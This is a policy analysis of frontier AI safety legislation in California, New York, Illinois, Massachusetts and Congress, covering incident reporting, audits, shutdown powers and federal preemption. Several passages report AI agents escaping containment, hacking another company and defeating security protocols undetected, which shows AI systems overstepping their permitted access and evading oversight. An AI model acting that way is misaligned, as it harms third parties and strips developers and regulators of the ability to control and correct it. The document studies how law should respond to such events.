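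The report is well informed, but its writers are not detached observers. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the California expert group and now works at Anthropic. Another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. They still see large gaps, and they want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

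Their point about incidents came after an embarrassing case in 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is unsurprising, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a hack falls far short of a catastrophe unless it does enormous damage. The best remaining argument for counting the incident would have been that the agents had deceived OpenAI and materially increased catastrophic risk.

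If SB 53 is meant to collect evidence before a disaster, this is a bad failure, because an escape that hurts nobody is the kind of warning a government should want. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original draft. He has a good case on reporting, because SB 1047's definition of an incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", even if nobody was injured. OpenAI could have argued that the hack did not demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, but it would have had to make that argument within 72 hours. It is much harder to know whether SB 1047 would have prevented the hack. The bill required protections against theft and misuse and a means of shutdown, but a developer can have all of these and still fail to notice what its agents are doing.

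### The tightening of autumn 2026

Governor Newsom responded with *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026. He cited apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that had defeated security protocols and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. He also blamed "a failure of leadership by the President and Congressional leaders" for the lack of federal action.

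The order gave state officials until 16 November to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. They had to consider at least four:

- Requiring large frontier developers to let independent verification organizations work on site in their laboratories.
- Requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file.
- Requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works.
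- Widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include loss-of-control events like those of 2026.

Three of the four resemble parts of SB 1047. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, pointed out that Newsom was reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. However, he was only asking about them, and the order put no new duty on any developer.

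It also told officials to speed up work on two laws that Newsom had signed earlier in September. SB 813 creates a system for certifying the independent verification organizations that will assess AI models for safety, and the state must publish its criteria for them by May 2027. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither law requires a developer to submit to an audit. If a company has an audit under SB 813 and someone later sues it over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability.

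This gives companies a modest incentive to hire auditors, and it may help create a profession that California will need if it ever makes audits mandatory. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning what AI evaluators do and what can go wrong.

The recommendations came out on 18 November, and they go well beyond SB 1047. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California listed these proposals:

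- The state, instead of the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI developers.
- Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of incidents and have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

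SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but the attorney general would have needed a court order to force a shutdown. A power to cap recursive self-improvement would go further, because it could slow the leading laboratories' progress, which neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 was meant to do. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the lawyer Charlie Bullock praised the report and described this power as a ban on recursive self-improvement. The governor's office describes it as a power to set limits, which a future governor might use sparingly or never.

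Newsom released the recommendations in Washington, D.C., and called on Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or use it as "a floor, not a ceiling". In his 2025 signing message, he had mainly wanted state and federal rules to match, but by November 2026 he was openly asking for floor preemption.

Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation and said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". Attorney General Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November, has proposed "speed limits" for AI, and there is also a new bill, the Assure Act. None of these proposals is law, and as of early December 2026, SB 53 is still California's only frontier measure that directly binds developers.

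### California's resolve

California became less willing to burden developers between 2024 and 2025. Its official account of the danger stayed just as alarming and became more explicit about loss of control. That is some evidence of sincere worry, but a legislature can describe a danger without requiring anyone to act on it. The duties it imposed are better evidence, and they were light. The legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily, so for those companies much of the law made an existing practice mandatory. A rival government could reasonably conclude that California cared enough about catastrophic risk to want information about it, but not enough to risk slowing down its most valuable industry.

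This conclusion fits Newsom better than it fits the legislature. Majorities in both chambers voted for the ban on unreasonable risk, the audits and the heavy penalties before Newsom vetoed the bill. Some legislators may have found it easier to vote for SB 1047 because they expected a veto, so the votes could overstate their resolve. But the bill would have become law if he had signed it, and some of the companies it would have bound were in their own state. According to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, industry lobbying also helped weaken SB 53. The final text therefore reflects what companies would tolerate as well as what its authors wanted.

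The tightening in 2026 makes Newsom's veto message look more sincere than it did at the time. He had said he wanted rules based on evidence, and he reopened the question within weeks of getting it. People who feel no concern about a danger don't usually become stricter when it starts to look real. However, he had also said that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and then signed a law under which developers mostly have to report incidents only after someone has been hurt.

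The recommendations also carry little political risk for Newsom. He leaves office in January, and many people see him as a possible presidential candidate. He gets the credit for tough proposals, while Becerra and the next legislature will have to persuade or defeat the companies. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on audits of frontier AI, urged him to call a special session or use the powers he already has. Doing either would be much stronger evidence of resolve than publishing a report.

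The legislature's next vote will show whether stricter rules have enough support to take effect quickly. A California bill normally takes effect the following January. To take effect sooner, it needs an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote, or one of a few other routes, such as the budget or emergency powers. SB 53 got more than two-thirds in both chambers, but it required little of developers. SB 1047 would have required much more, and it fell short of two-thirds in the Assembly. If mandatory audits and shutdown powers attract only as many votes as SB 1047 did, an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not bind developers until January 2028.

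## New York's RAISE Act and the spread of California's model

In June 2025, less than nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York's legislature passed a bill with many of the same terms. By March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature had revised it to closely resemble SB 53. Illinois then copied much of the revised version and added an audit requirement, and the Massachusetts Senate has voted to require more than Illinois does. How much these states add to the evidence from California depends on how independently they decided.

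### The bill New York passed

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) also lists two Republicans, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, among the Senate sponsors. Both chambers passed the bill on 12 June 2025, according to Plural Policy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025). The Senate passed it 58 to 1, and the Assembly by more than five to one.

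The bill applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also covered some of their smaller models made by knowledge distillation, which means using a larger model to train a smaller one. A "critical harm" meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. If someone else used the model to cause the harm, the developer was responsible only if its actions were a substantial factor, the misuse was foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented it.

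A developer could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included most internal use, but not training or evaluation. Developers also had to publish a safety protocol and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could seek fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* claims that New York passed an audit requirement and later removed it, but the text passed in June did not include one. The bill required audits when Bores introduced it, and legislators removed them by amendment before that vote, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

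Much of this came from SB 1047, including the $100 million cost test, the 72-hour deadline and the ban on unreasonable risk. Both bills defined one kind of incident as a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". So New York was borrowing from California before SB 53 became law, using a bill that Newsom had vetoed.

### What Hochul signed

The legislature delivered the bill to Hochul on 9 December 2025, two days before Trump signed his order against state AI laws. She signed it on 19 December. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she made her signature conditional on changes that legislators had agreed to pass in the new year. New York governors often use such changes,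 which are called chapter amendments.

The June text therefore became law in December, with its ban and heavy fines. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) sensibly told developers to prepare for the promised version instead. Hochul signed that version on 27 March 2026. The June text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law, so on a literal reading New York's ban on unreasonably dangerous frontier models was in force for eight days.

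| | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Size of harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
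| Unreasonable risk | No deployment | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, for events that demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life; most kinds of incident require actual harm |
| Who receives them | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
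| Takes effect | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The amending bill from the New York State Senate repeals the first version of the act and adopts SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, its ten subjects for a safety framework, and its four kinds of critical safety incident, much of it word for word. The new text therefore has the same gap that kept California from learning about the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. Under the first version, from June, OpenAI would at least have had to consider whether the hack demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

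New York did not copy everything. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes a law that closely tracks California's but differs in a few important ways. Some of the differences make New York's law stricter:

- Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, against 15 days in California.
- Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years, naming their main owners, and pay a share of the new office's costs. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current one.
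- A developer that follows an approved federal standard for incident reports must still send New York copies.
- The new office can write rules, and MultiState notes that these may include "additional reporting or publication requirements".

The disclosure statement is a kind of registration, which CSET gave as an example of a sunk cost, but completing it costs little for a company with $500 million in revenue. The power to write rules may matter more, since it lets New York tighten some of the duties without another vote in the legislature. But New York's law, unlike California's and Illinois's, has no whistleblower protections.

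### Illinois adds an audit

The Illinois House passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 27 May 2026. Pritzker announced the same day that he would sign it (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*), and he signed it on 6 July. The votes were 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to MeriTalk SLG. Democrats hold 78 of the 118 House seats and 40 of the 59 Senate seats, so at least 32 Republican representatives and 12 Republican senators voted yes. This Republican support makes the law hard to explain as a Democratic fight with Trump.

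The Illinois law clearly draws on California's and New York's. An Illinois bill from earlier in the year, described in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), followed SB 53 so closely that it would even have created a consortium, as SB 53 did to plan a public computing cluster. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the three enacted laws "very similar" in scope and substance, except for Illinois's audit.

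John Bailey compared the three laws in October 2026 for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. His approval suggests that the shared model is light enough to be acceptable to people who usually dislike regulation.

Illinois goes further by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies with the law, including with its own safety framework. An auditor could catch a company that promised to test for biological weapons risk and didn't. But a company that promised very little could pass easily without making its models any safer.

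Most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Of the three state laws, only California's is in force in December 2026, and Congress has until the start of 2028 to preempt the Illinois audit requirement before it takes effect.

### The Massachusetts proposal

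Barry Finegold, a Democratic state senator, filed a frontier AI bill in Massachusetts in January 2025, months before SB 53 became law. By July 2026 the proposal had become part of an economic development bill and had taken on California's language. The text the Massachusetts Senate passed on 24 July has the same title as SB 53's main part, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It uses New York's scale of fines and has an annual audit like Illinois's. The drafters left in a few references to a "subdivision", the California and New York term for what Massachusetts calls a subsection.

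The day before, a Senator Rush had offered an amendment, printed separately (Massachusetts Senate, 2026), that added the most demanding duty any state has seriously considered since SB 1047. At least every 120 days, a large developer would have to let outside evaluators assess each type of catastrophic risk from its models, including the most capable ones. The evaluators would also judge how far the models could automate AI research, then publish a report stating whether they disagreed with the company's own account of the danger.

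Donnie Fowler, who handles state policy for OpenAI, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together (quoted by Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). He meant this as a criticism, but the evaluations' thoroughness is also why they would tell the public more. OpenAI warns that the evaluations would delay the release of models that could help defend against cyberattacks, and it wants other states to match Illinois. Anthropic supports the Massachusetts proposal. Massachusetts could not use the findings to stop a company from developing a model, so even this proposal is far from SB 1047's ban.

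The proposal also addresses two weaknesses in the existing laws. A developer would have to report any theft of model weights, and any loss of control that materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. Evaluators also could not depend financially on the companies they assess. A developer could still pay them at market rates if no other funding existed, but the attorney general would look into licensing evaluators and paying them from pooled funds. These rules for evaluators partly address Bullock's worry that auditors will compete by being lenient.

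It may not become law. The House passed its own version of the economic development bill, without any frontier AI rules, by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July, and six negotiators have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July (Mendelsohn, 2026, in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Finegold is one of the six. Bills that don't reach Governor Maura Healey by 5 January 2027 expire, and the House majority leader, Michael Moran, doubts that the legislature will finish all the bills still in negotiation (Lisinski, 2026, in *Lower your expectations*). Healey didn't include the AI rules in her own economic development proposal. In September she called for federal regulation of AI instead (NewBostonPost, 2026, in *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’*).

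### How much a copied law counts

Three states' laws would each add evidence of American concern if the states had studied the danger separately and reached the same view, but states that copy California's text may only be repeating that state's judgment.

In the earlier illustrative calculation, one state law raised the probability of broad concern from 0.30 to 0.41, because a law was 1.6 times as likely if concern was broad as if it was local. Three independent laws would have raised it to 0.64. For New York and Illinois, however, the ratio must take into account that California already had a law to copy. If these states would have copied it whether concern was broad or local, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 0.41.

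A ratio of 1 seems too low, but there are good reasons to go below 1.6. Copying saves a state the work of drafting. It also costs companies very little, because a developer that already publishes a safety framework for California can point New York to the same page. A politician can therefore take credit for AI safety without much of a fight, which makes a copied law more likely even in a state where few people are worried. Suppose the chance of a copied law is 0.9 if concern is broad and 0.75 if it is local, a ratio of 1.2. All three laws together then give:

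(0.30 / 0.70) × 1.6 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 0.99

These are odds of about 1 to 1, or a probability of 0.50. If the audit makes Illinois's law as informative as California's, the Illinois ratio returns to 1.6 and the probability rises to 0.57.

The argument for giving Illinois the higher ratio is that a wish to spare companies conflicting duties doesn't explain why the state added an audit. A state that departs from the template has made its own choice, and the departures in Illinois and in the Massachusetts Senate's text mostly make the rules stricter. The main evidence against this view is the March amendments to the RAISE Act, in which New York gave up its ban and most of its fines, partly to match California.

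But a wish for consistency can't fully explain even New York's law. It explains why the law resembles California's, but a state that only wanted to spare companies conflicting duties could have passed nothing. States also don't automatically copy California. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds only a handful of bills on catastrophic harm each session among thousands of state AI bills. Most states have not copied SB 53, which is some evidence that concern is local.

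A worried legislator might also copy another state's law on purpose. Sponsors in Illinois wanted the states to drive a national standard, and lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A common text makes it harder for companies to complain about fifty sets of rules and for Congress to cite that complaint as a reason for preemption. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, but the complaint hasn't ended. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by lawyers at another firm (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), still describes an "emerging patchwork".

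On 3 September 2026, the five lead lawmakers behind the three laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, asking the leading AI companies to agree on a pace of development that third parties could verify. They wrote that such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe caused by the race to build more capable systems. None of their laws requires anything similar. The statement is good evidence that the five are more frightened than their laws suggest. But it is also evidence that they work together, so their views shouldn't count as five independent judgments of the danger. And they are only five of the hundreds of legislators who voted for these laws.

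For New York, the June 2025 vote is better evidence than the final law. Legislators approved a ban on unreasonable risk before California had passed SB 53, knowing that Newsom had vetoed a similar ban. Although they borrowed the text, they didn't have the political safety of following a law that another governor had signed.

### Signing under a federal threat

Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump ordered his attorney general to challenge state AI laws, but the timing is weaker evidence of defiance than it seems. New York's constitution normally gives a governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill once the legislature delivers it, so she had to decide by about 20 December regardless of Trump's order.

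Hochul could have vetoed the bill, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. She signed it, but only after legislators had agreed to drop the ban, cut the maximum fines by 90 percent and delay the law's start until 2027. Signing showed some resolve against Washington, but she risked little, because the law required little more of developers than California's already did.

Trump's threat may have helped weaken the law, but it isn't needed to explain the retreat. California had gone from a ban to disclosure before Trump's order existed, and New York's companies and governor had the same reasons to want a lighter law. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights blames heavy industry influence during months of negotiations.

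Illinois is better evidence of resolve. Its legislators had almost six months to think about the order, and they passed a duty that neither California nor New York had imposed. The risk was still limited, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the bill and hardly any legislator opposed it. The Massachusetts evaluations would be a harder test of resolve, because they would impose a new cost on every large developer, OpenAI objects to them, and Healey would have to sign them into law while trying to attract AI companies to her state.

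## Attempts in Congress to block state AI laws

Congress can override state AI laws, including those on frontier models, and its members have worked on at least six proposals to do so since May 2025. The first would not have replaced the state laws with federal rules, but one from July 2026 would let the Commerce Department shut down a dangerous model.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium to the budget bill that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, general laws that treated AI like other technology, and laws with criminal penalties. New York and California could still have passed the RAISE Act and SB 53, but their attorneys general could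 not have enforced them until 2035.

The House passed the whole budget bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said in June that she hadn't known it contained the moratorium. She said she would have voted no if she had known, which would have defeated the bill.

Republicans used the budget bill because a procedure called reconciliation lets the Senate pass it by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to end debate. But senators can strike out provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget, and a ban on enforcing state laws has no obvious effect on it. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money. A state that took the money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws.

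After the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz limited the condition to $500 million in new funds. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording still endangered the existing $42 billion broadband program. Under either reading, the condition threatened frontier laws less than the House text did, because California could have given up the money and kept its law.

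On 29 June, Cruz made a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. They cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive practices, and people's rights over their own name, voice and likeness. Tennessee had passed such a law, the ELVIS Act, in 2024 to stop AI from imitating musicians' voices. But even exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and companies could have used that phrase to challenge almost any of them.

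Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it early on 1 July by 99 to 1. Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against.

### The reasons senators gave

The opposition was much smaller than the 99 votes suggest. With 53 seats and the vice president to break ties, Republicans could have kept the moratorium if no more than three of them had defected. Once Cruz had lost Blackburn and a few others, the provision was going to fail, and nobody had much to gain by defending it in the middle of the night. Most of the other Republicans would probably have accepted it as part of the budget.

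Blackburn said that the deal would still let technology companies exploit children, performers and conservatives. She wanted Congress to pass national rules on children's safety and privacy before it stopped the states from acting. Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called the moratorium a giveaway to big companies, and Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, thought states should be free to experiment. Cruz also made an economic case for the moratorium, arguing that state regulation would hold back the market, according to Quinlan. Quinlan also describes letters of protest from state officials.

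Hardly anyone in the Senate talked about mass casualties. Greene, in the House, came closest, saying that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years and that preventing states from regulating it was potentially dangerous.

The Cruz-Blackburn deal is better evidence than the speeches, because its exemptions listed the state laws that a wavering Republican wanted to keep. Laws on catastrophic risk were not among them, and there is no sign that the deal collapsed because they were left out. The Senate would probably have voted the same way even if no senator had ever worried about an AI catastrophe. It is reasonable to conclude from the vote that senators would not leave AI almost unregulated for a decade, but it is almost no evidence that they feared frontier models.

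### The defense bill and the trade offer

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 with the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members like to attach unrelated measures to it. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was seeking support for language against state AI laws, and Trump told Republicans to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". Trump's reasons, as Quinlan quotes them, were economic growth, competition with China and "Woke AI".

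This time the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats, and Brian Schatz of Hawaii had already called the plan "a poison pill". Some Republicans wanted to keep state laws that address fraud or harm to children, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The same article expected Trump to keep opposing safety laws like the RAISE Act even if he gave way on fraud and child safety. So frontier laws still had few Republican defenders in Washington. The leaders left preemption out of the bill in December, and Scalise said they would look for another place to put it.

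In June 2026 the White House tried to buy the votes it lacked. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, citing Axios, described a package that would block state AI regulation for three years. In exchange, Congress would pass age verification rules and two other bills:

- The Kids Online Safety Act, which would make online platforms take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to children.
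- The NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over AI copies of their voice and likeness.

Blackburn was leading the work on the text. Her position had not changed much, since she had said a year earlier that Congress should protect children before it overrode the states. But her role confirms that she never made protection from catastrophes a condition for overriding them. The package would presumably have blocked SB 53, and nothing on that list would have replaced it. Free speech groups objected to the online safety rules, and Congress has not passed the package.

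### The Great American AI Act

The first serious proposal for a federal substitute came the same month. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the draft bill from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, began with a title on governing frontier AI. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years and imposed federal transparency and auditing duties. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, using SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage. They could have been fined up to $1 million a day, Roll Call reported.

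Observers disagreed about what the draft would do to the state frontier laws. The Washington Examiner wrote that it would not override them. Trahan's office said that the laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". But Roll Call noted that the draft had no separate category for federalized laws. It would block state laws on model development, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that these could include all three.

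The Examiner was therefore probably wrong. California could not have enforced SB 53's framework rules for three years, though its attorney general could have enforced similar federal ones. SB 53 would have remained law, and the state could presumably have enforced its framework rules once the block expired. If Congress had passed the draft in 2026, the block would have expired in 2029, after Trump had left office.

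Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. The states could not have responded to new dangers in model development during those three years. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

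### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's second bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is narrower and much tougher than their first. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, so vague promises would no longer be enough.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
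| Safety framework | Must cover ten subjects, but the company chooses what to promise | Must meet federal minimum requirements |
| Outside checks | None required | Annual audit of compliance; continuing assessment for the very largest developers |
| Theft of weights or loss of control | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | Reportable even if nobody is hurt |
| Power to stop a model | None | The commerce secretary can suspend its development, release or internal use |
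| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees responsible for handling safety risks | No channel for reporting violations |

The spending test would cover a laboratory that spends billions on a powerful model before it has much to sell, a kind of company that SB 53 mostly doesn't cover. The wider definition of an incident would probably have included the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, although the bill doesn't define exactly what counts as losing control of a model.

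The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organization. It would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking both probability and size into account. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $1 billion, so on a simple calculation the model would pass if its expected benefits were worth $2 billion. Many people would not call that acceptable, particularly if the benefits went to the company and the losses to everyone else, and the bill doesn't say whose benefits count.

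A verifier would lose its license if it stopped being independent of the industry, or if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous and it had not warned about the problem. These rules address the worry about lenient auditors. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

The secretary could then issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, without advance notice if the danger was too close to allow it. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding of danger. The developer could ask for a hearing and later go to court. A company that defied an order for 30 days could be fined $300 million for a single violation, and anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. No state law in force or yet to take effect gives officials such a power.

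### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. This ban would not expire, unlike the one in the June draft. States could still pass general laws, regulate people who use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases.

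The bill doesn't define "new", which leaves SB 53's fate uncertain. If the word covers only obligations that a state creates after the bill becomes law, SB 53 survives, but California can't tighten it. If it covers any obligation that goes beyond the federal rules, California could lose every part of SB 53 that exceeds those rules. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, describes the bill as overriding "new state laws", which fits the first reading. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that the clause is "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples. A court would start from the bill's text, so the sponsors should have defined the term if they wanted to be sure of their reading.

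If the sponsors' reading prevailed, California might also have to stop enforcing its own rule before the federal one began. The preemption clause has no delayed start, but developers would not have to publish their first federal frameworks until a year after the bill became law.

SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive on either reading, because they cover what employees disclose, while the three areas cover disclosures by developers and checks by outsiders. Their survival matters because the federal bill has no substitute for them, as Americans for Responsible Innovation notes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

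The clause also doesn't mention state bans or shutdown orders. California's November proposals for independent testing would fall within the three areas, but its proposals to shut down models and cap recursive self-improvement apparently would not. Read literally, the bill might stop California from requiring a report from a developer but let it ban the developer's model. The sponsors seem unlikely to have intended this result. A court might still decide that a state shutdown power conflicted with the federal one.

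Someone who preferred the text of the federal rules might still worry about who would administer them. The commerce secretary appoints the under secretary, who could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. State attorneys general could sue over violations of the verification rules, but a federal lawsuit would pause a state's suit. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore sue first and settle on lenient terms. Until January 2029, these powers would belong to the Trump administration, which has shown little enthusiasm for binding rules. A person who feared AI could reasonably prefer SB 53's weaker duties because California's attorney general can enforce them without federal approval.

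### The move to a floor

On 19 November 2026, sixteen days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trahan published revisions that would switch the FRONTIER Act to floor preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill would then override only state laws that are less protective than it is.

California could then enact its November proposals even if Congress passed the bill, but it is unclear whether SB 53 would survive. If judges compared whole laws, SB 53 would probably be preempted, because it does not require audits and defines an incident very narrowly. If they compared one duty at a time, California could keep any part that was stricter than its federal counterpart. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective", and companies would have a strong incentive to litigate that question.

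The SAFE AI Act outline, published on the same day, also proposes a floor. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, want safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and a limited emergency power to stop dangerous models. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Maloy saying that the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". SB 53 would remain in force at least where it was stricter, though the details can't be checked until the sponsors publish a full text. Maloy's support is slight evidence against the party view, since she is a Republican from a Republican state defending the same freedom that California wants.

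### Concern or the price of a deal

The federal bills now fit the jurisdiction view much better. In 2025, the moratorium's supporters offered nothing to replace the state laws. By July 2026, the leading House bill would have replaced SB 53 with rules stricter on most points, and it borrowed almost all of SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* suggests that state laws could serve as a blueprint for national preemption, and Obernolte and Trahan seem to have used them that way.

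Cruz has also changed his position. In September 2026 he was negotiating with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, over the bill that would override state laws but let the government block unsafe models. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and they could challenge a blocked release in federal court. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats. The negotiators accepted that someone should run safety tests, and Stan reported that they disagreed mainly about who should do it.

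But preemption's supporters may have added safety rules only because they could not win without them. They had failed to pass preemption in the budget bill and again in the defense bill. Even a Republican who cared only about stopping the states would have had good reason to offer Democrats a federal substitute. The change also came after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, in April 2026. Bullock thinks the announcement transformed the debate in Washington. So some members may have become more worried about AI, while others may simply have recognized that a deal required safety rules.

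The contents of the FRONTIER Act help a little to distinguish these explanations. Its sponsors could have sought Democratic votes just by copying SB 53, but they added a power to shut down models, with prison terms for people who willfully disobey. Republicans who thought the danger was imaginary would be unlikely to sponsor that. The jurisdiction view is therefore fairly convincing for Obernolte and his Republican cosponsors, and plausible for Cruz in 2026. It is much weaker for the White House, which was offering rules on children and deepfakes in exchange for preempting state AI laws in the same month as the first Obernolte-Trahan draft.

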